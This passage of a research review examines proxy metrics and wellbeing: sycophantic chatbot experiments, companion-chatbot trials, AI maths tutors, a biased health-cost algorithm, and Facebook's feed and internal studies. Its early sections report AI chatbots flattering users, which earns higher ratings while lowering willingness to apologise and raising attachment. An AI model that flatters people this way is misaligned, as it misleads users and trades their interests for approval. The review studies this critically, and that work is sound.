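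Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference the flattering replies made, in points on seven-point scales. All 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

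| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When writing to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. In one of the experiments, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but flattery influenced them just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no significant difference to participants' judgements.

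These experiments provide stronger evidence about ratings than a correlation could. Consider four invented replies to someone who has quarrelled with a friend:

| Reply | User's rating | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and honest | 6 | 8 |
| Clear and flattering | 7 | 6 |
| Muddled and honest | 2 | 4 |
| Muddled and flattering | 3 | 2 |

Ratings and benefit have a correlation of 0.76, because people both like clear replies and benefit from them. Training on ratings would still favour a clear, flattering reply over a clear, honest one, so a developer who checked only the correlation would wrongly think ratings a good proxy. An experiment that changes only the flattery reveals this problem, because the rating rises while the benefit falls. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that stubborn people seek out flattering chatbots. Flattery made these people less willing to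 repair a relationship, and training on ratings would reward it, but this does not show that ratings are useless in general.

The result also depends on whether willingness to apologise is a good outcome. It is reasonable to treat it as one in the imagined disputes, where other people had judged the participant to be in the wrong. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them. The researchers also measured intentions at the end of one session and did not find out whether anyone later apologised, the friendship recovered, or people who said they would use the chatbot again did so.

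### Flattery compared with neutral answers

The study also compared approval only with criticism, so the criticism might explain most of the difference between the groups. It could have made people more willing to apologise and also annoyed them into giving low ratings, while approval had very little effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group to test this, because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

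Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked GPT-4o for a reply without telling it to take a side, then used the model again to remove any approving language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering version did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from criticism, although blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes.

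The main experiment randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it, but they ended up less satisfied with their real-world interactions, scoring them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

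Participants also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that always seems to understand raises the standard people hold their friends to. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation led participants to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD).

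So a flattering chatbot can earn better ratings and still leave people less satisfied with their social lives, even when compared with a neutral chatbot. The evidence for lower social satisfaction is modest. It was an exploratory measure, and three of the four primary outcomes showed no significant difference between the flattering and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above the average person. The chatbots also did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being. But with about 340 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.21 SD or larger, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

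Letting people choose a chatbot's style may not help. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, whereas a third would have picked it by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Companionship and advice over several weeks

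Companies also tune chatbots to be pleasant company, and the longer trials test how talking to one regularly affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

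The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

The randomised comparisons showed less harm. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

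Even these comparisons partly undo the random assignment, because the analysis adjusted for daily use, which the assignment itself affected. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, so someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness over the four weeks could have been caused by something else, such as a holiday or a change of season.

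People who choose an AI confidant may also respond differently from people assigned to one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT experiment with a similar design. According to its full title, such support is better only for people who choose it, but shifts preferences even when they do not. If so, an experiment that assigns everyone to use a chatbot may underestimate how much chatbots benefit willing users.

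In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an AI companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire for company or support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

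Only 155 people finished the trial, giving it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD. A dramatic effect on the average user is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a benefit or harm several times as large as the effect of leaving Facebook. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported a larger and more positive effect on their relationships. However, the trial did not assign them to see Replika that way, and their scores on the separate social health scale showed no such pattern.

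*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

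Following the advice did not lead to greater well-being. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on a combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who had followed the advice had improved more than people who had not, but this was also true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with a personal problem. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. A company that counted how often users acted on its chatbot's suggestions would be measuring influence, and this trial gives no reason to treat that as a measure of benefit.

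The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial shows that advice was no better than small talk, not that chatbots have no effect. Both kinds of conversation may help briefly. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that short conversations on emotional topics improved people's momentary happiness. In the British trial, talking about hobbies had a similar effect, which had faded by the follow-up. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, just under 1% of participants would have seen at least one.

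### Varying the dose of friendliness

Institute researchers and colleagues built five versions of a chatbot, because comparing only two can miss an effect that peaks between them (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They started with the open model Llama-3.1-70B and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They made the model warmer by adding this pattern, called a *steering vector*, and colder by subtracting it. A multiplier λ sets the strength, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest.

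They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Developers usually collect preferences after a single conversation, when the advantage of warmth is largest.

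On attachment, by contrast, users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. This gap widened over the month, although sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). The emotional health result is precise enough to pass an equivalence test even with a margin of 0.05 SD, so this trial gives better evidence of no meaningful effect than the Replika trial does.

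People liked the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) best, and it also produced the most attachment. The warmest version put people off. An engineer who adjusted warmth to maximise ratings might therefore stop near the point of greatest attachment, without having improved anyone's emotional health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as a λ of 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

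The researchers also sorted participants by how their feelings changed. In 23% of them, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. The warm versions produced about one more such person for every 23 users than the cold ones. That label overstates the evidence, since nobody diagnosed these people and their health did not measurably suffer. The researchers also assigned conversation topics at random, and emotional topics left people 0.06 SD worse off than politics did. Comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped slightly and talking about feelings made no difference, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

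None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, and their participants had not sought out an AI companion. A year-long survey has followed users of the companion app Character.AI, but it did not assign anyone to use the app.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Learning is easier to test than well-being, because researchers can take the chatbot away and set an exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; later published in *PNAS*) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then students practised problems and sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

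About fifty classes took part, and each worked under one of three conditions during practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutoring version, also built on GPT-4, which had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and which gave hints instead of answers. The average scores, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences, were:

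| | No chatbot | Plain chatbot | Tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. The tutoring chatbot raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The 90% confidence interval for its effect on exam scores, worked out from the published standard error, runs from about −0.09 to +0.06 SD. The effect was therefore too small to matter by an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 SD. A company that judged either chatbot by practice scores would have concluded that it worked very well.

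Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring chatbot thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been as misleading as the practice scores.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" But the chatbot was right only 51% of the time, so its mistakes could also have misled them. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared problems on which it often erred with problems on which it rarely did. They estimate that a plain chatbot that made no mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 percentage points, roughly two thirds of the full effect. This supports the crutch explanation, although the estimate by itself is not statistically different from zero. The tutoring version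 both had the right answers and withheld them from students, so its better exam results do not show which change mattered more.

Other experiments have found a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three by Liu and colleagues. In these, AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but they then persisted less and did worse when working without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored substantially worse on a later test.

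Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from a plain chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half were allowed to use AI and were given GPT-4o. That half scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they scored 0.21 SD higher on a surprise test (p = 0.068) and also wrote better essays without help.

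The first of these results may be too high. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the immediate test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules a week later, so the second result does not have this problem, though it is statistically less certain.

The conflict with the Turkish result may come from how students used the chatbot. More than half of the American students who were allowed AI asked it to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes report that the gains faded for students who had the AI write for them, which would fit the crutch explanation. But only about seven students, 9% of AI users, mainly used it that way, and they chose to do so rather than being assigned to it. The tasks also differed. A student can copy the answer to a practice problem without learning the method, whereas someone who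 reads an explanation of gene editing has probably learned some of what the test covers.

Trials of chatbots designed for teaching have also found benefits:

- In an undergraduate physics course, students learned more in the short run from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026).
- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five British schools. Those who had support from Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.
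- In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, mathematics scores rose by 17% with hints from ChatGPT and by 1.85% with no help.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier experiments and found that access to AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But the products and comparisons varied widely. Some studies tested ordinary chatbots and others specially built tutors, some compared AI with no help and others with human teaching, and some let students decide how long to study. A school choosing a product would learn more from a trial of that product, followed by an exam taken without it, than from this average.

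### Older and newer models

Nearly all of these trials used models that are now well behind the best available. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023. The trials by Fang, Luettgau, Ibrahim, and Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, which was first released in May 2024. Kirk and colleagues needed an open model much smaller than the leading ones.

Cheng, Ibrahim and Kirk all set the chatbot's behaviour deliberately, so their results should apply roughly to any model that behaves the same way, including newer ones. The 49% figure, however, does not show how often models released since then behave that way. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred advice from AI models to the most popular advice on Reddit, and they preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. If less flattering models also seem less warm or helpful, a developer who tunes for ratings will be tempted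 to bring the flattery back.

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning. This comparison provides little evidence about models that rarely make mistakes in school mathematics. Such a model would mislead fewer students than the one in the Turkish trial, but it would also make copying more rewarding, because students who asked for the answer would nearly always get the right one.

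## Observational studies, audits and companies' internal research

Researchers studying a system that a hospital or company already runs often cannot experiment on it and have only records of what happened. If those records contain both the proxy and the outcome for the same people, an auditor can still check directly whether people with the same proxy score have similar outcomes.

### A health score that predicted cost

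Many American hospitals run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind then scored about 200 million Americans a year. The product's stated purpose was to identify health needs, but its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

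At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted a doctor to consider it. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, bills and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested whether patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

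E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

They ran the test once with cost as Y and once with health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

In testing, the score predicted the cost of care accurately but understated Black patients' health needs, because their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap probably arose because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care and had less reason to trust doctors. Hiding patients' race from the software could not have prevented this, since it never used race.

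Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first model and 12.1% under the second, so the change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Black patients' share rose less than in the simulation, at least partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict.

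Doctors made the final decision for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced.

A count of diagnosed conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because people get fewer diagnoses when they see doctors less often. The researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that Black patients were sicker on those measures too. But the audit did not measure how much missing the programme harmed patients' health, and relied instead on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

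The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth Review. It worked with the researchers to test a target that combined cost with health, and this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The day after the study came out, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In May 2024 the HHS Office for Civil Rights, part of the US health department, published an anti-discrimination rule that applies to tools for predicting patients' risk. The 2019 figures come from one product at one hospital and may not resemble those for tools in use now.

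### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The hospital's records included both the score and the patients' health. Social media companies record use in great detail, but outsiders usually have to look elsewhere for data on users' mental health. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used a long-running survey of American students. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. The researchers collected the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges, and the survey's organisers matched these to more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008.

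Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. In an invented example, average distress rises from 50 to 54 at a college that gets Facebook and from 47 to 49 at one that is still waiting. The estimated effect is

(54 − 50) − (49 − 47) = 2.

Lasting differences between the colleges cancel out, as does anything that affects all students equally, such as a recession.

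The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that distress would have changed by the same amount at both colleges if neither had received Facebook. A *confounder*, something that influences both exposure and outcome, would bias the result only if it changed at about the time Facebook arrived. This is a real risk because Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. If pressure at selective colleges had also begun to rise in 2004, the estimated effect of Facebook would have included the resulting distress.

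Braghieri and colleagues checked for such differences and found that, in the semesters before Facebook arrived, distress was not rising faster at the colleges about to receive it. Allowing each group of colleges its own steady trend reduced the estimate only from 0.085 to 0.077 SD. They also compared students who answered the same survey at the same college but had spent different lengths of time there with access to Facebook, a comparison that does not require parallel trends across colleges. None of these checks can exclude another change that coincided with Facebook's arrival, but together they make the assumption of parallel trends fairly credible.

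The preferred estimate is that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). This is equivalent to an estimated two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from 25% to 27%.

The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate is an average over everyone at a college, including the roughly 15% without a profile. This makes the study especially useful because, unlike the deactivation experiments, it compares whole communities with and without the platform. Its estimate for severe depression, 0.07 SD, is close to the 0.09 SD for feeling depressed in the 2018 deactivation experiment. This might mean that people's own use matters more than their friends' use, but the studies differ in so many ways that the match could be a coincidence.

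In 2004 and 2005, Facebook had no news feed and, as Allcott and colleagues point out, less than a hundredth of the users it later had. Students used it by visiting one another's profiles. The harm was greater among those likely to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as students who lived off campus and missed its social life. The study is good evidence that a social network can make a community slightly unhappier, but it provides no evidence about tuning, because there was no engagement-ranked feed. If profiles alone had this effect, a less strongly tuned feed might not remove it.

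Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook could account for 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. They warn that the estimate depends on the assumption, among others, that Facebook's effect stayed the same throughout. That assumption is hard to believe because the product changed so much over those years.

### Surveys of teenagers

Most studies of social media and well-being survey people about how much they use it and how they feel, then correlate the answers, without a staggered launch to use as a natural experiment. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), in the *World Happiness Report 2026*, did this with a 2022 survey of more than 260,000 15-year-olds in 47 countries.

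Time on social media correlated with life satisfaction at −0.08 among girls and −0.02 among boys. Even among girls, it accounted for less than 1% of the differences in satisfaction within a country. A sense of belonging at school correlated much more strongly with satisfaction, at 0.34 for girls and 0.27 for boys. Heavy users were less satisfied than light users, but people who used social media for under an hour a day were more satisfied than those who did not use it.

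Helliwell and colleagues make no causal claims about these patterns. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media because they lack friends or things to do (*reverse causation*). The researchers think this makes the decline at high levels of use look steeper than the true effect. Confounding could explain the low satisfaction of non-users, who may be poorer or more isolated than their classmates. The reported hours are also unreliable, since the sum over seven online activities was more than three times the total that students gave elsewhere in the same survey.

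Helliwell and colleagues also compare platforms using a Mexican survey. People who often used WhatsApp and Facebook were happier, while users of X, Instagram and TikTok tended to report more negative emotions and mental health problems. The researchers call the first two "social connection" platforms and the other three "algorithmic content" platforms, and conclude that design matters. It may, but Facebook also ranks its feed by algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. People with large families and many friends also have more reason to use WhatsApp, and would probably be happier than someone with nobody to message even if they didn't use it. The researchers adjusted for social and economic circumstances, but that may not capture how many friends a person has.

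In the same volume, *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) concludes that the harm is large enough to show up in national statistics. It lists seven kinds of evidence, including surveys, experiments, studies that follow people over time and companies' own documents. The publisher, the Wellbeing Research Centre (2026), notes that contributors interpret the evidence quite differently. Seven kinds of evidence are more persuasive than one only if they have different weaknesses. A survey taken once and a survey repeated a year later can both mislead because lonely people go online more, so agreement between the two surveys adds little.

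Helliwell and colleagues also tried to explain why young people's well-being has fallen further in the United States than in Britain and Ireland. The hours that American teenagers spend online could account for only 8% of the difference among girls and 5% among boys, even if the correlation between time online and life satisfaction were entirely causal. They used the British and Irish correlation because the American survey had no question about life satisfaction.

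### Following chatbot users for a year

A *panel study* surveys the same people more than once, which can show whether use comes before a change in well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. According to the paper's full title, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

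The timing of the measurements makes this result less informative than it sounds. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, after adjustment for their initial well-being and later use (−0.03 SD, p = 0.51). The negative result combines two associations. People who used chatbots more at the start also used them more at the end, and people who used them more at the end had lower well-being at that time. The second association is between two answers from the same survey. The data would look the same if, for example, the breakup of a marriage a month earlier had made someone feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

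The explanation about human company has a similar problem. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who did so were less happy. But Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. People with little company may have sought out chatbots, rather than chatbots replacing company. The estimated effect through this route is also tiny, at about −0.02 SD.

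Attrition is a further worry, since 63% of the participants did not return. Most had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavier users were less likely to come back, and so were happier people. In a panel, uneven dropout can create a false correlation. Suppose that a panel begins with 100 people in each of four groups:

| | Started | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, happy | 100 | 20 |
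| Heavy use, unhappy | 100 | 40 |
| Light use, happy | 100 | 40 |
| Light use, unhappy | 100 | 40 |

At the start, half of the heavy users and half of the light users are happy. Only a third of the heavy users who answer the follow-up survey are happy, because happy heavy users are less likely to answer it. Heavy use now appears to be associated with unhappiness, even though nobody's mood has changed.

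Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction*, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. They acknowledge that the correction cannot remove bias from causes they did not measure. The panel is useful for showing how companionship develops over a year, which no experiment has yet done, but it is weak evidence that chatbots make people unhappy.

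### Checking correlations against an experiment

Researchers often suspect that a correlation exaggerates an effect, so some discount it. That would be reasonable if the bias always had the same direction. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiment allowed a direct test, because researchers could compare its trustworthy estimates of the effect with the correlation between use and mood in the same large group of people.

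Allcott and colleagues applied two standard non-experimental methods to these data. One compared people who used the platforms more with people who used them less, adjusting for their known characteristics. The other followed changes in the same people over time, as a panel study does. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the wrong sign, so no rule of thumb, such as halving every correlation, would have corrected them.

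A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen when the true effect is small. In the experiment's initial survey, Republicans' mood was 0.48 SD better than Democrats', after adjustment for other characteristics. If the share of Democrats were 12.5 percentage points higher among heavy users than among light users, that alone would create a gap in mood of

0.48 × 0.125 = 0.06 SD,

which is the whole estimated effect of leaving Facebook. If it were 12.5 points lower, the gap would have the opposite sign and could cancel a real effect. Researchers can adjust for party because they asked about it. They cannot adjust for equally important traits that they did not ask about, such as how someone's marriage is going.

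Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that included 226 correlational studies of social media and well-being. Even a collection that large can estimate the correlation very precisely and still be wrong about the effect. But the test does not discredit all research without random assignment, because it did not cover designs like the Facebook rollout study, where the timing of exposure did not depend on how individual students felt. It also casts little doubt on very large effects, since only a similarly large confounder could explain them away.

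### Project Mercury

Companies can run experiments that outsiders cannot, so their own research could help settle whether their systems cause harm. But the public has seen much of it only through leaks and lawsuits, so it is important to distinguish what a company's documents contain from what its opponents allege about them.

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation study called Project Mercury. Lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms made the study public in a court filing in November 2025. They quote an internal document in which Meta's staff reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

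The lawyers allege that Meta then cancelled further work and hid evidence that its products cause harm. Meta replies that it stopped because the study's method was flawed, and that the lawyers quoted selectively. According to the filing, Meta's staff had blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, which is a claim about demand effects.

The objection is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation study, including the published ones. It is a reason to run a better experiment rather than discard the result. Project Mercury's reported result is in the same direction as that of the 2020 election experiment, but the election experiment could not measure the effect of the first week away, which Project Mercury studied.

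The quoted passage gives no effect size, sample size or margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement was closer to 0.06 SD or 0.5 SD, or whether it could have been due to chance. Meta could resolve much of the dispute by releasing the full results, so outsiders could examine the method as they can for the election experiment.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

A second set of documents concerns how Facebook tuned its feed. In January 2018 Facebook announced that the feed would favour posts that led to conversations between friends and relatives, and would give less weight to passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

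Facebook's engineers used a score they called *meaningful social interactions*. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 articles on documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen, a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five, and a substantial comment for 30. The score also gave more weight to interactions between people who were close. Comments plausibly indicate a good conversation, but people also write long ones when they are furious.

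The documents show that Facebook's own researchers came to think the change was backfiring. They found that misinformation and violent or hostile material were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new score rewarded. Political parties in Europe told the company they had moved towards more negative messages because these now spread further. An experiment on scattered individual users would have missed this adversarial failure.

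Some staff proposed removing the part of the score that predicted how far a post would spread. Facebook did so for political and health content, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if that would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions. If the memo is accurate, the company had begun to treat its proxy as the goal. Facebook replied that any ranking can have flaws that people exploit, that it had a team to find and fix them, and that its algorithm was not the cause of the world's political divisions.

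The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook eventually reduced the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity did not fall. This suggests that managers may have overestimated how much activity they would lose.

This is some of the best public evidence of proxy decoupling in a large feed, because it includes the company's own diagnosis of why its score had gone wrong. But the findings concern the content people saw and what publishers and parties chose to post. They do not show that the 2018 change lowered anyone's well-being, which Zuckerberg had promised to improve.

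### The lawsuits

Families, school districts and US states have brought thousands of claims against social media companies, which have made many more documents public. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the trial where YouTube's Cristos Goodrow had testified. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta and YouTube disputed the verdicts against them and said they would appeal. The Project Mercury filing comes from the school districts' federal case, which neither verdict decided.

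A verdict is also weak evidence of a product's average effect on users. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had substantially harmed one young woman. Their negligence could have done so even if the average effect were zero, and a verdict for the companies would not have shown that their products were harmless. The documents are more useful to researchers than the verdicts, but lawyers chose which ones to show the court.

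### Which results become public

If companies publish their reassuring studies and lawyers reveal the alarming ones, the public record can be wrong in both directions. Suppose that a company runs 100 studies of how its feed affects mood, that the true effect is −0.05 SD, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 SD. The company publishes only the studies in which the estimate is above zero. Lawyers later obtain the rest and present those with statistically significant harm. On average, the results would divide like this:

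| | Number of studies | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes | 16 | +0.03 SD |
| Lawyers present in court | 17 | −0.12 SD |
| Nobody outside sees | 67 | −0.05 SD |

Every study in the example is honest and competent. Even so, a reader of the company's research blog would conclude that the feed cheers people up slightly, and someone following the trial would think it more than twice as harmful as it is. As a group, the unseen studies are the most accurate. Carefully checking each published paper would not reveal the problem, because the bias comes from which studies were made public.

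If the company had to register each study publicly before seeing its results, outsiders would know that it had started 100 studies and reported 16, and they could ask about the other 84. Registration does not oblige the company to answer, so it works best with a commitment to publish, like the one in the 2020 election study. Registration would also make it harder for a company to call a method flawed only after seeing an unwelcome result, since critics could check whether the company had accepted that method in its plan.

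Outside access lets independent researchers analyse data that the company would rather leave alone. Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the health score because they got data through a hospital that used the software. The manufacturer confirmed the bias only after they had found it. The EU's Digital Services Act could eventually give researchers similar access to platforms' data, including the results of internal experiments.

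Both remedies could discourage research if companies can choose whether to do any. A company that expects every unfavourable finding to be used in court may decide not to measure well-being, leaving nothing to register or request. Regulators could avoid this by requiring large platforms to measure specified outcomes regularly, with an outside body choosing the questions and publishing the answers.

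## How to tell proxy decoupling from sufficiency failure

If a regulator made a company measure well-being every year, the company might learn that its proxy had risen while well-being had stayed flat, but it still would not know what to change. In proxy decoupling, the company needs a different objective, or needs to optimise the old one less strongly. In sufficiency failure, the old objective is worth keeping, but somebody has to supply the missing input. A school that mistook proxy decoupling for sufficiency failure might buy reading lessons but keep a harmful tutoring program.

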